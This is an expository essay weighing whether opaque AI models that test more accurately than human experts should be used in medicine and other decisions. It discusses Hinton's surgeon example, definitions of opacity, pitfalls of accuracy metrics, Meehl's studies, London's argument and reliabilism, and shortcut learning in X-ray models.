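# Whether to use a model that is more accurate than human experts but cannot be inspected

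## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

An opaque model, or "black box", is a computer model that gets from input to answer by steps no person can follow in terms that explain the answer. Many of the models that now read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying or score loan applications are opaque, because their method of sorting cases comes from training on very large numbers of examples and nobody writes it down. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on fairness in medical AI, reports that some algorithms have outperformed human specialists at tasks including disease detection, X-ray classification and the estimation of readmission risk. Doctors, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an opaque model that outperforms specialists should replace them.

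Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, put the choice in its best-known form in a 2020 social media post. He asked readers to imagine that they have cancer and must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

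Some experts had already recommended banning opaque systems from high-stakes decisions, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) notes. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, quotes a December 2018 interview from a G7 conference in Montreal, in which Hinton said he had relevant technical expertise on one policy question, whether regulators should insist that developers can explain how their systems work. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* makes his sympathies plain. In it, he writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he can write another 2 that lacks them. He says radiologists reading a scan are in the same position.

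The example is a strong argument against a ban. For every hundred patients sent to the human surgeon because of a ban, ten who would otherwise have been cured will stay ill. Anyone who favours the ban has to say what those ten patients get in return.

But the example also treats both cure rates as known, which nobody could take for granted in a hospital. Two equally skilled surgeons could have different records because their patients differed. If each cured 95% of early cancers and 55% of late ones, but seven in eight of the machine's patients had early cancers and only five in eight of the human's did, their cure rates would still be 90% for the machine and 80% for the human. With only 50 patients each, a ten-point gap is also compatible with the human being slightly the better surgeon.

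The example also assumes that the cure rates will last, but tumours, equipment and referral habits can all change after the rates are measured. It assumes that only the cure matters, leaving out what happens to the patients who are not cured (ten deaths on the operating table may be worse than twenty recurrences that a second operation can treat), whether anyone can learn from the failures, and who is responsible for them. It also leaves out other options, such as a human surgeon who consults the machine, or a simpler machine that cures 88% and whose every step a colleague can check.

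In surgery the choice is still mostly hypothetical. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, reports that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. But Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes research in which large amounts of general-purpose data made surgical AI worse at tasks as simple as recognising the instruments in an image. The choice is already a practical one in diagnosis and prognosis. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises it for the judgement that further treatment would not help a patient. An opaque model might predict the outcome better than the doctors. But these cases often turn into disputes because the family cannot tell what the doctors expect, or whether they are withdrawing treatment because it is futile or because it is scarce, and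 better predictions alone would not end such disputes.

Members of the public asked to weigh the choice tend to side with Hinton about medicine and to hesitate elsewhere. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each of 18 people, that deliberated for five days over AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained. The jurors favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios. In the other two they valued explanation as much or more, partly because an explanation lets people learn and try to do better next time. The juries were small, but *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports compatible results from seven studies with 2,475 participants. At every level of accuracy, people wanted AI they could understand,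 and they wanted it more when stakes were high and resources scarce, but they put accuracy first when they could not have both. These findings do not settle whether the preferences are wise, though they suggest that "only the outcome matters" is a more natural assumption about an operation than about other decisions.

### Why a model may be opaque

People call a model a black box for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

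One reason is secrecy. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, belongs to a company that does not disclose how it works. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin counts it as a black box only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that the calculation is simple enough to follow. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases of this general kind, in which the bank or court could find out the reasons for a decision but the person affected cannot. A judge can order disclosure, which largely solves the problem, though somebody must still be able to read the code. A secret model that is simple inside is therefore not opaque in the sense defined above, which covers models that even their makers cannot follow.

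A model can also be hard to inspect because of its size. In a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) with a million branches, each question makes sense on its own, such as whether the patient is over 65 or whether the blood pressure is below 90, but nobody could survey the whole tree. When a model combines the votes of thousands of such trees, even the route to a single answer is too long to take in. More time and better tools help with this problem, because every piece is readable.

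They may not help when the opacity comes from form. A small neural network might contain so little arithmetic that a student could work through it by hand in an afternoon, but she still wouldn't know why the answer was "malignant". Each intermediate number is a weighted mixture of the brightness of many pixels, and it need not correspond to any feature a radiologist could name, such as an irregular edge or a calcium deposit. Large neural networks are opaque in both size and form, so publishing the code and all the numbers inside one would tell a doctor little more about why it gave its answer.

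The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. In 2004 he called a simulation epistemically opaque ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge") because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder). His 2009 definition, which Müller quotes, is more exact. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that bear on whether to believe the result.

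This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so a model can be opaque to a patient but clear to an engineer, or opaque today but clear after ten years of research. It is also very demanding, because the change from "most steps" to "all" means that a single unknown element makes a process opaque. By that standard, a pocket calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, and a radiologist's eye is opaque to the radiologist. So the definition alone cannot show that machines are more opaque than experts. A later version by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, also in Müller, is less demanding. It requires that the person lack access to, and be unable to survey, all the steps of the *justification*. Müller thinks this is nearer to what bothers people. Someone who asks why the bank refused her a credit card wants the reasons that would make the refusal right or wrong, and a complete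 causal history of the computation would not supply them.

### Explaining, advising and deciding

Inspecting an answer means examining how the model reached it, which is different from checking whether it is right. A doctor can check a model's diagnosis with a biopsy without learning how the model reached it.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow the actual calculation behind each answer. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of AI in surgery, lists logistic regression (which adds up weighted factors to get a probability), decision trees and sets of rules as examples. Hospitals have long used similar methods on paper, such as the CURB-65 score for pneumonia, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. If the total is 3, anyone can see which three points produced it, remove one they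 think is wrong and see what changes.

A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's answer that a separate method produces afterwards. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) describes the usual arrangement as a secondary, "white box" model built to explain the primary one. The widely used tool LIME, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the opaque model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to those changes. The formula is easy to read, but it is a second model, and its explanation may not match what the first model did. CURB-65 avoids this problem because its calculation is also its explanation.

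The word "explain" is also ambiguous. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* uses the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, when experts cannot say how the training data produced the numbers inside a model, and inference opacity, when they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Training is so sensitive to detail that even the order of the examples can change the result. A patient who asks "why did it say that about me?" is asking about inference, and post hoc explanations mostly address that question.

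How much any of this matters depends partly on what the model is allowed to do. A model advises when it gives its answer to a person, who can weigh it against other evidence and reject it. It decides when its answer is carried out without that review, as when a system declines a loan or clears a scan that no radiologist has looked at. Hinton's surgeon is an extreme case of deciding, because an operation involves a long series of choices and a colleague could not review each one. The distinction is less firm in practice, since an advising model that nobody ever overrules is effectively deciding.

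### What "more accurate" means

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The term causes at least as much confusion as the others in the debate, even though it is the only one that sounds uncontroversial.

In a group of 1,000 people, 10 are ill. An expert finds 9 of them and raises 50 false alarms among the healthy. A model finds 5 and raises 5 false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases found, and specificity is the share of non-cases correctly cleared.

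| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found (of 10) | 9 | 5 |
| Ill people missed | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy people cleared (of 990) | 940 | 985 |
| False alarms | 50 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 99.0% |

The model is four points more accurate than the expert, but it misses five patients where the expert misses one. A rule that declared everybody healthy would also be 99.0% accurate. When few people are ill, accuracy depends mostly on the healthy cases, so a high score mostly shows that a model rarely labels anyone ill.

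Whether the expert or the model does less harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. The expert finds four more patients but raises 45 more false alarms. If missing a patient is worse than about eleven false alarms, the expert is the better choice, and many people would set that ratio far higher for a treatable cancer. For a mild condition whose follow-up test is dangerous, the model might be the better choice. Somebody has to judge the ratio, because it can't be measured.

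The ranking can also change with the mix of patients. If the expert and the model both move to a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and their sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the expert is then 94.0% accurate and the model 89.6%. A claim that a model "is more accurate than doctors" is therefore incomplete without a description of the patient group.

Finally, most models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. With a lower threshold, the model in the table would find more of the ill but wrongly flag more of the healthy. Researchers often avoid the choice by plotting the share of the ill that a model finds against the share of the healthy that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. They then report the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss. *“Just” accuracy?* describes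 this as the usual way to compare medical AI with physicians. The area is a fair summary of how well a model separates the ill from the healthy, but a hospital has to run the model at one threshold, and its patients are affected by the errors made at that threshold.

### Where the dispute came from

The demand that medical software explain itself predates the software now in question. In the 1980s, "expert systems" advised doctors by applying rules that programmers had collected from specialists. William Swartout, a computer scientist, argued in 1983 that such a program should meet the standard of a human consultant. A physician can ask a consultant whether some factor was considered or how much a finding counted, and the consultant can show that sound medical principles support the answer. Swartout thought that printing out the rules was not enough, because they showed what the program did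 but left out the knowledge that justified them, which the programmer had not put into the program. Critics have since replied that much successful medicine could not meet Swartout's standard either.

Swartout's programs had rules to print. Deep learning, which became the dominant method for image recognition in the 2010s, does not use such rules. Its neural networks pass data through many layers and adjust the numbers inside until the outputs match the labels on past cases, and nobody enters any medical principles. Accuracy rose, but the justification that Swartout wanted became harder to get.

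Language models then seemed to bring it back, because they can write out a chain of reasoning in ordinary medical English before giving an answer. But the written reasoning may not be the process that produced the answer. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* says this depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the problem is hard enough, the model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the steps do produce the answer. If it is easy, such as spotting an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, the model may write an explanation only because of its training, and could give the same answer without one.

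## The argument that greater accuracy is enough

Hinton's surgeon persuades by example. Anyone who wants to carry the lesson over to a scan, a loan or a parole hearing needs a general argument, and the usual one runs as follows:

1. Wrong decisions harm the people they concern.
2. The opaque model makes fewer wrong decisions than the expert who would otherwise decide.
3. Being able to inspect the expert's decisions brings no benefit that outweighs the extra errors.
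4. So the hospital, bank or court should use the model.

Some errors do more harm than others, so "fewer wrong decisions" has to mean less harm from wrong decisions. The conclusion then follows if harms and benefits are all that matter and the expert and the model are the only options.

### What an explanation would have to be worth

Suppose, generously, that the human surgeon can give every patient an explanation worth having. If 100 patients go to her instead of to the machine, they get 100 explanations, but ten fewer of them are cured. Each explanation therefore has to be worth at least a tenth of a cure, or two years of life if a cure gives a patient twenty more years. Patients might well want to know why their surgeon cut where she did, but few would give up two years of life to find out.

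The harm from choosing a less accurate human who can explain a decision depends on how much more accurate the machine is. If the machine cured 81% of patients and the human 80%, choosing the human would lower a patient's chance of a cure by one percentage point, or about ten weeks of life on average, and some patients might accept that for an explanation. The harm is also smaller when someone can undo the error. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reconsider next month, so a few extra wrong refusals may be acceptable if applicants get reasons they can act on.

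Explanations might also help later patients, if colleagues who can follow the surgeon's reasoning learn from her failures. This benefit can be counted in cures too. If the learning raises her cure rate from 80% by two points every year while the machine's stays at 90%, she draws level in the sixth year. But her total number of cures does not match the machine's until the eleventh year, when she would have to cure every patient. Learning from explanations would have to be extraordinarily fast to make up for a ten-point handicap.

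### The record of formulas against experts

In 1954 the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, somebody enters the facts into an equation or a table and reads off the answer. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two and found hardly any in which the clinicians did better.

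Grove and Meehl's 1996 survey of 136 studies, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The most cited figures come from a 2000 paper by Grove, Zald and colleagues. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they substantially outperformed the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies. The two papers cover much the same research, so neither independently confirms the other.

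The formula had no substantial advantage in more than half of these studies, so the results are less lopsided than people sometimes suggest. Experts rarely won either, so most of those studies must have been near ties. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so even a tie weakens the case for paying for expert judgement. Later comparisons of hiring and admissions decisions have produced similar results.

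Psychologists who have reviewed this work distinguish collecting information from combining it. People are good at collecting it but less good at combining it. An interviewer can notice that a patient hesitates before answering a question about suicide, which no formula in Meehl's day could do. But once the interviewer has written down a rating, an equation gives it the same weight every time, while a clinician may weigh it differently from one day to the next.

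The winning formulas were mostly simple tables, charts and weighted sums that anyone could check. The reviews also found that the type of formula mattered much less than whether a person or a formula combined the information. Meehl's record is therefore strong evidence for mechanical prediction, but it offers almost no support for using formulas that cannot be inspected. If anything, it suggests that a points score like CURB-65 might capture most of the available gain.

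Meehl's studies began with facts that somebody had already recorded. A neural network that reads a scan extracts its own facts from the pixels, and nobody has a simple weighted sum that does the same. We therefore can't tell from this evidence how an opaque model would compare with a simple one, or with a radiologist, at reading scans.

Meehl himself allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. That person needs to know the formula's inputs but doesn't need to follow the arithmetic. An image model's inputs are all the pixels, so a doctor who notices something odd in an image often cannot tell whether the model's prediction already reflects it.

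### London's case from the history of medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known medical version of the argument in 2019. He was responding to Swartout's demand that medical software justify its advice as a human consultant would.

London traces this ideal to Aristotle, who described a practitioner with long experience but no theory. This practitioner has noticed that chicken keeps people healthy and prescribes it without knowing why it works. Someone with only theory knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. The full expert knows that lean meat is healthy and that chicken is lean, and can therefore explain the prescription. Aristotle ranked the full expert highest, but he observed that people with only experience often get better results than people with only theory. He thought that when we can't have both, knowing the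 particular facts matters more for acting well.

Structural engineers can meet the higher standard, because they understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. London argues that doctors usually can't. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They also make daily judgements about patients who differ from the people in any trial, and often could not explain the basis for those judgements.

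In his more disturbing examples, doctors did have an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Doctors relied on a theory of how drugs act when they gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants, which harmed the women and used up scarce resources. Researchers in another trial gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, but stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though there was presumably a plausible explanation of why each would work.

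London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation. Applying this to models, he argues that a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler will miss more disease, or send more healthy people for tests they don't need. Without concrete assurance that patients gain something in return, he writes, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". His objection therefore doesn't apply where someone can point to a real benefit for patients in a particular case.

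He also thinks that being able to read a model can do harm. One model for predicting readmission to hospital associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of coming back. A doctor who sees this has learned nothing about how to keep the patient well, but might be tempted to treat the association as a cause. (London gives a similar reading of a well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.)

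He attaches conditions that make his position much stricter than "use whatever scores best". He thinks regulators should clear a model for specific tasks, as they clear a drug for specific conditions, and discourage other uses. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the range of places where it will be used, and look for the limits beyond which it fails. Before doctors rely on it, researchers should compare it with current care in a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time, and measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. The hospital should then keep auditing it as practice changes.

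The history strongly supports the demand for testing, but it gives less support to the claim that inspection adds nothing. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies trusted an untested theory, and their mistake is no reason to think that having an explanation makes a tested treatment worse. Inspecting a model also differs from believing a theory of disease. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London with the case of a model that separated pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies perfectly. Researchers who inspected the model found that it relied on snow in the background. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere.

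London could correctly answer that a test with huskies in snow and wolves on grass would have exposed the fault without anyone looking inside the model, but the tester would first have to suspect that snow mattered. In this case, inspecting the model led people to suspect this before anyone had relied on it. Yoon and colleagues add that developers can find and fix faults this way on a computer, far more cheaply than a drug company can learn from a failed trial.

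The comparison with drugs has another weak point. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a trial to ordinary patients, as long as the trial included people like them. A model's performance can fall sharply even in another hospital in the same city, because it depends on how each hospital's cameras and record systems turn patients into data, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in both. A successful trial therefore gives less assurance about a model than about a drug, and London's later audits matter more than the comparison suggests.

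### What makes a model reliable

London needs proven accuracy to mean more than a good score, and philosophers of knowledge have tried to explain what more it could mean. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, gave the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make you another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. This is true even if you don't know how either machine works.

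Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come from outside it. They describe four sources:

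- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and their contacts, the other from movements between populations.
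- *A history of successes and failures* with similar methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts have their own quirks.

Ordinary reliabilists require only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also think that a researcher who trusts a method of checking should be able to give reasons for trusting it. They imagine a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of residents. If the program that produces the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

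In 2021 Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied the same four sources to medical AI. They thought transparency might be an extra safeguard but could not justify trust by itself. Some of the sources work less well for neural networks than for simulations. Programmers can check a simulation against equations they chose, but they have no equation for "malignant" to compare a neural network's result with, even if they can confirm that the training code ran properly. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they learned from the same pictures, since five networks may agree because they all rely on snow in the pictures.

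Grote complains that the account is too vague to use because it does not specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) explains more fully why a test score isn't enough. The paper discusses a 2016 experiment in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. The area under the curve was 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, the network would rate the criminal's as the more criminal about 95 times in 100. Wu and Zhang ran several checks to rule out a fluke. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about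 the level of chance. When they changed its architecture, the high accuracy remained. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán concludes that the network does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, however accurately it sorts photographs. This seems to conflict with London's historical account, because aspirin had no known mechanism either. I think we can reconcile the two by looking at what the tests measured.

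Patients who took aspirin had less pain, which was what the doctors wanted. Wu and Zhang tested whether a network could sort the photographs in their own collection by their labels. The criminal label meant that a person had a conviction or was wanted by the police, which depends on police and courts as well as on what the person did. The two sets of photographs may also have differed in ways unrelated to crime, although Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing.

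In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) set out the current version of the theory, which sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first type covers technical performance, including what kinds of error a model makes and how well it performs when conditions change. There was some evidence of this type for Wu and Zhang's face classifier. The second type concerns whether the model fits the science of its subject. For a model that predicts sepsis, that includes whether "sepsis" in the data is what clinicians mean by the word, and whether the balance of missed cases and false alarms is medically acceptable. The face classifier fails on this second type. The third type concerns institutions, such as who trains the users, tracks errors after installation and tells doctors when an update changes the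 model.

On this view, reliability comes in degrees, no single indicator is enough to establish it, and good evidence can go out of date. Reliabilists are the philosophers most willing to accept opaque models, but a hospital that buys a model because it beat radiologists in one published comparison still falls well short of their standard. The theory does not yet provide a way to determine how much evidence is enough.

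### Whether other methods can replace inspection

A reliable model might still be unfair. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who ask for interpretability usually want it for another purpose, such as getting a justified or fair answer, and that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways. Grote places her among the pragmatists, who hold that opacity is a problem when it interferes with some purpose. On this view, anyone who objects to an opaque model has to explain what they need to find out and why they can find it out only by inspecting the model.

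The other means of justification are the ones that reliabilists list. An auditor can check fairness from the results by comparing Black and white patients who received the same risk score. If the Black patients are sicker, the score understates their needs, whatever calculation produced it.

Yoon and colleagues describe how Ziad Obermeyer and his co-workers uncovered bias against Black Americans in a secret commercial algorithm that insurers applied to millions of people every year. The researchers could not see how the algorithm worked, but they had large, detailed data sets and a good deal of ingenuity. Yoon and colleagues use the case to argue for interpretability, because seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the job much easier.

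The case partly supports both sides. Krishnan is right that people can discover unfairness without inspecting the model. But they need detailed records, which patients and journalists rarely have, and they may have to wait for the results of the decisions, by which time the model has already affected people. Inspection could begin before anyone uses the model, but it can also be falsely reassuring, because a formula that leaves out race can still disadvantage a racial group through postcode or past spending on care. An auditor would therefore have to study the results of an inspectable model too.

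Krishnan's approach works better when the purpose of inspection is to learn about the model than when it is to tell someone about her own case. A woman whose loan application has failed may be glad to hear that the bank's model makes equally few errors in every group, but she still doesn't know why it rejected her application.

### Which premise bears the weight

Almost everyone accepts that wrong decisions do harm. The dispute is over whether the model really makes fewer of them than human experts do, and whether being able to inspect how decisions are made is worth any extra errors. The answer to one question affects the answer to the other.

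The claim that a model makes fewer errors than experts can mean that it made fewer in a test, or that it will make fewer among the people it is about to be used on. The claim about the test is fairly easy to establish, but inspection would still be useful for finding out whether the advantage will last. If the claim about future cases is true, inspection is much less useful, but that claim is far harder to establish, and inspection may be part of the evidence for it. The argument looks easy only when its defender proves the claim about the test and then reasons as if the claim about future cases had been proved.

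An invented example shows how much the risk of a shortcut can matter. A model is right in 95% of test cases and an expert in 90%. The hospital thinks there is a one in five chance that the model relies on a shortcut and would be right in only 60% of the hospital's own cases. The model's expected accuracy at the hospital is therefore 88%, which is lower than the expert's. If further checks cut the chance of a shortcut to one in twenty, the expected accuracy rises to just over 93%. That gain of about five points is as large as the model's advantage over the expert in the test. The hospital could check for a shortcut by looking inside the model or by testing it on local patients. If local testing can reduce the risk as much at a lower cost, London and Krishnan have a good case for relying on it.

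The argument also depends, more than it seems to, on the assumption that the only options are the human expert and the opaque model. Meehl's record is a reason to consider a simple, open formula as well. If an interpretable model cured 88% of patients, choosing it over the opaque one would mean two fewer cures per hundred patients, compared with ten fewer for choosing the human expert. The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest when the alternative is a clearly worse expert. When the alternative is an open model that is only slightly worse, much depends on how sure anyone can be that the small difference is real.

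Proof that a model has a lasting advantage in accuracy would not fully support the third premise, because some reasons for wanting to inspect a model have nothing to do with how many errors it makes. For example, a defendant who cannot find out why a court's model rated him dangerous has no way to answer the case against him, even if the rating is correct.

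## Whether a measured advantage holds in use

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 test cases correctly and an expert answers 80 of another 100. The gap is ten points, but a second test would probably give a different one, because some batches of cases happen to be harder than others. Statisticians express this sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 5 points, and the interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from about 0 to 20 points. With 1,000 cases each and the same percentages, it would run from about 7 to 13.

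Researchers can sometimes learn more by giving the model and the expert the same cases. If the model is right on ten of 100 cases that the expert got wrong, and makes no new mistakes, the interval around the ten-point gap shrinks to about 4 to 16 points. If it is right on 18 that the expert got wrong but wrong on 8 that the expert got right, the gap is still ten points, but the interval is about 0 to 20 again. The ten-point gap also doesn't show that those eight patients would be worse off with the model.

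Choosing the model with the highest test score adds another error. Suppose ten companies offer models that are each right 85% of the time, and each model is tested on its own set of 100 cases. By luck alone, the best of the ten will get about 90 right. A hospital that buys that model should expect it to be right 85% of the time.

These calculations account only for chance in which cases were selected. If the test differs from ordinary practice, a larger test of the same kind won't correct for that. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, describes a Microsoft system that was tested on 56 difficult cases and reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* describes two other systems, Germany's Mira and Google's Amie,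 that matched doctors at clinical reasoning and beat them at parts of diagnosis and treatment, but the patients were text-only simulations.

The test may also cover only part of the doctor's job. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, an expert panel discusses eye examinations in which a professional looks for several conditions at once while the AI tool looks for one. Even if the tool detects that condition more accurately, patients could be worse off after the switch because their other conditions might be missed.

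### Whether the answer key was right

Researchers calculate accuracy by comparing a model's answers with labels, each of which is meant to be the correct answer for a case. If a panel of radiologists supplies the labels and gets 5% of them wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 95%, while one that differs from it only by copying all the panel's mistakes will score 100%.

Specialists disagree about how to define some conditions. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several definitions in current use. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) studied a sepsis model trained on local patients and found that its ability to separate cases from non-cases, its false alarm rate and how much warning it gave all varied considerably with the definition. A hospital could therefore buy a model that accurately predicts something slightly different from what its doctors are trying to prevent.

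Other labels are missing, and which ones are missing depends on the experts' own decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him, so a model can be checked only against the people judges chose to release. Suppose defendants who seem agitated in court are riskier and judges tend to jail them, but the records don't mention agitation. The jailed defendants are then riskier than released defendants with identical records, and a model trained only on the released ones will underestimate the danger of releasing the others.

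In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues found a partial way round this problem. Judges there received broadly similar mixes of cases, but some were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can let the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Because everyone in both groups was released, their outcomes are known, and the comparison shows whether the model or the strict judge was better at choosing the extra ten to jail.

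The model did better than the judges. The team's simulations suggested that it could cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to return to court, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more crime. But the method can test only whether the model should jail people whom a lenient judge released. For people whom even the lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions to estimate what they would have done if released.

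The same gap exists in medicine. Doctors biopsy patients with suspicious findings, so a cancer that both the radiologist and the model missed is recorded in the test data as a healthy case.

### The asthma patients

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, applied to the same records, produced readable rules, and one rule predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

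Doctors could explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted low risk would have taken away the treatment that made the prediction true. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the team decided not to use it on patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, used the case with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) to argue for models in which a doctor can see and change how much asthma counts.

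On their reading, inspection caught an error that would have killed people. London denies that the model made an error. Patients with asthma did die less often under the care that hospitals gave them. The model correctly predicted who would die given standard care, and it could have helped doctors find patients who needed more than that. The mistake was to use it to predict who would die without treatment, which could not be determined from those records. London adds that with fuller records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have shown that asthma without intensive care is dangerous. To prevent this kind of misuse, he wants regulators to clear models only for specific tasks.

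London is right about the cause, but the only test that would have exposed it was a trial that acted on the model's predictions, and that would have meant sending people with asthma home. The model would have passed a test on more records from the same hospitals, since the asthma patients in those records survived too. It would also have passed if run silently alongside the doctors, because they would have kept sending these patients to intensive care. Reading the model's rules was safer than any of these tests because it could reveal the problem without changing anyone's care.

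However, the doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Every patient's survival in those records depended partly on treatment, so other weights in the model were probably misleading too. The doctors would have missed a wrong weight for a less familiar condition if it looked plausible. Correcting the asthma weight would have left these other errors in place, but London asks whether records of treated patients can show who is safe without treatment, and that question applies to all these errors.

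### From one hospital to another

Models that read chest X-rays can also rely on misleading cues, as happened with the snow behind the huskies. In 2018, the physician John Zech and his colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could also identify almost always which institution an image came from, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. It could therefore score well on pneumonia largely by recognising Mount Sinai images. The area under the curve was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but about 0.82 on images from a third institution, in Indiana.

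A test that mixes institutions, as this one did, can make the shortcut more useful, even though it looks more demanding than a test at one hospital. Holding back an entire hospital from training is a better check, but it finds only the shortcuts that fail at that hospital.

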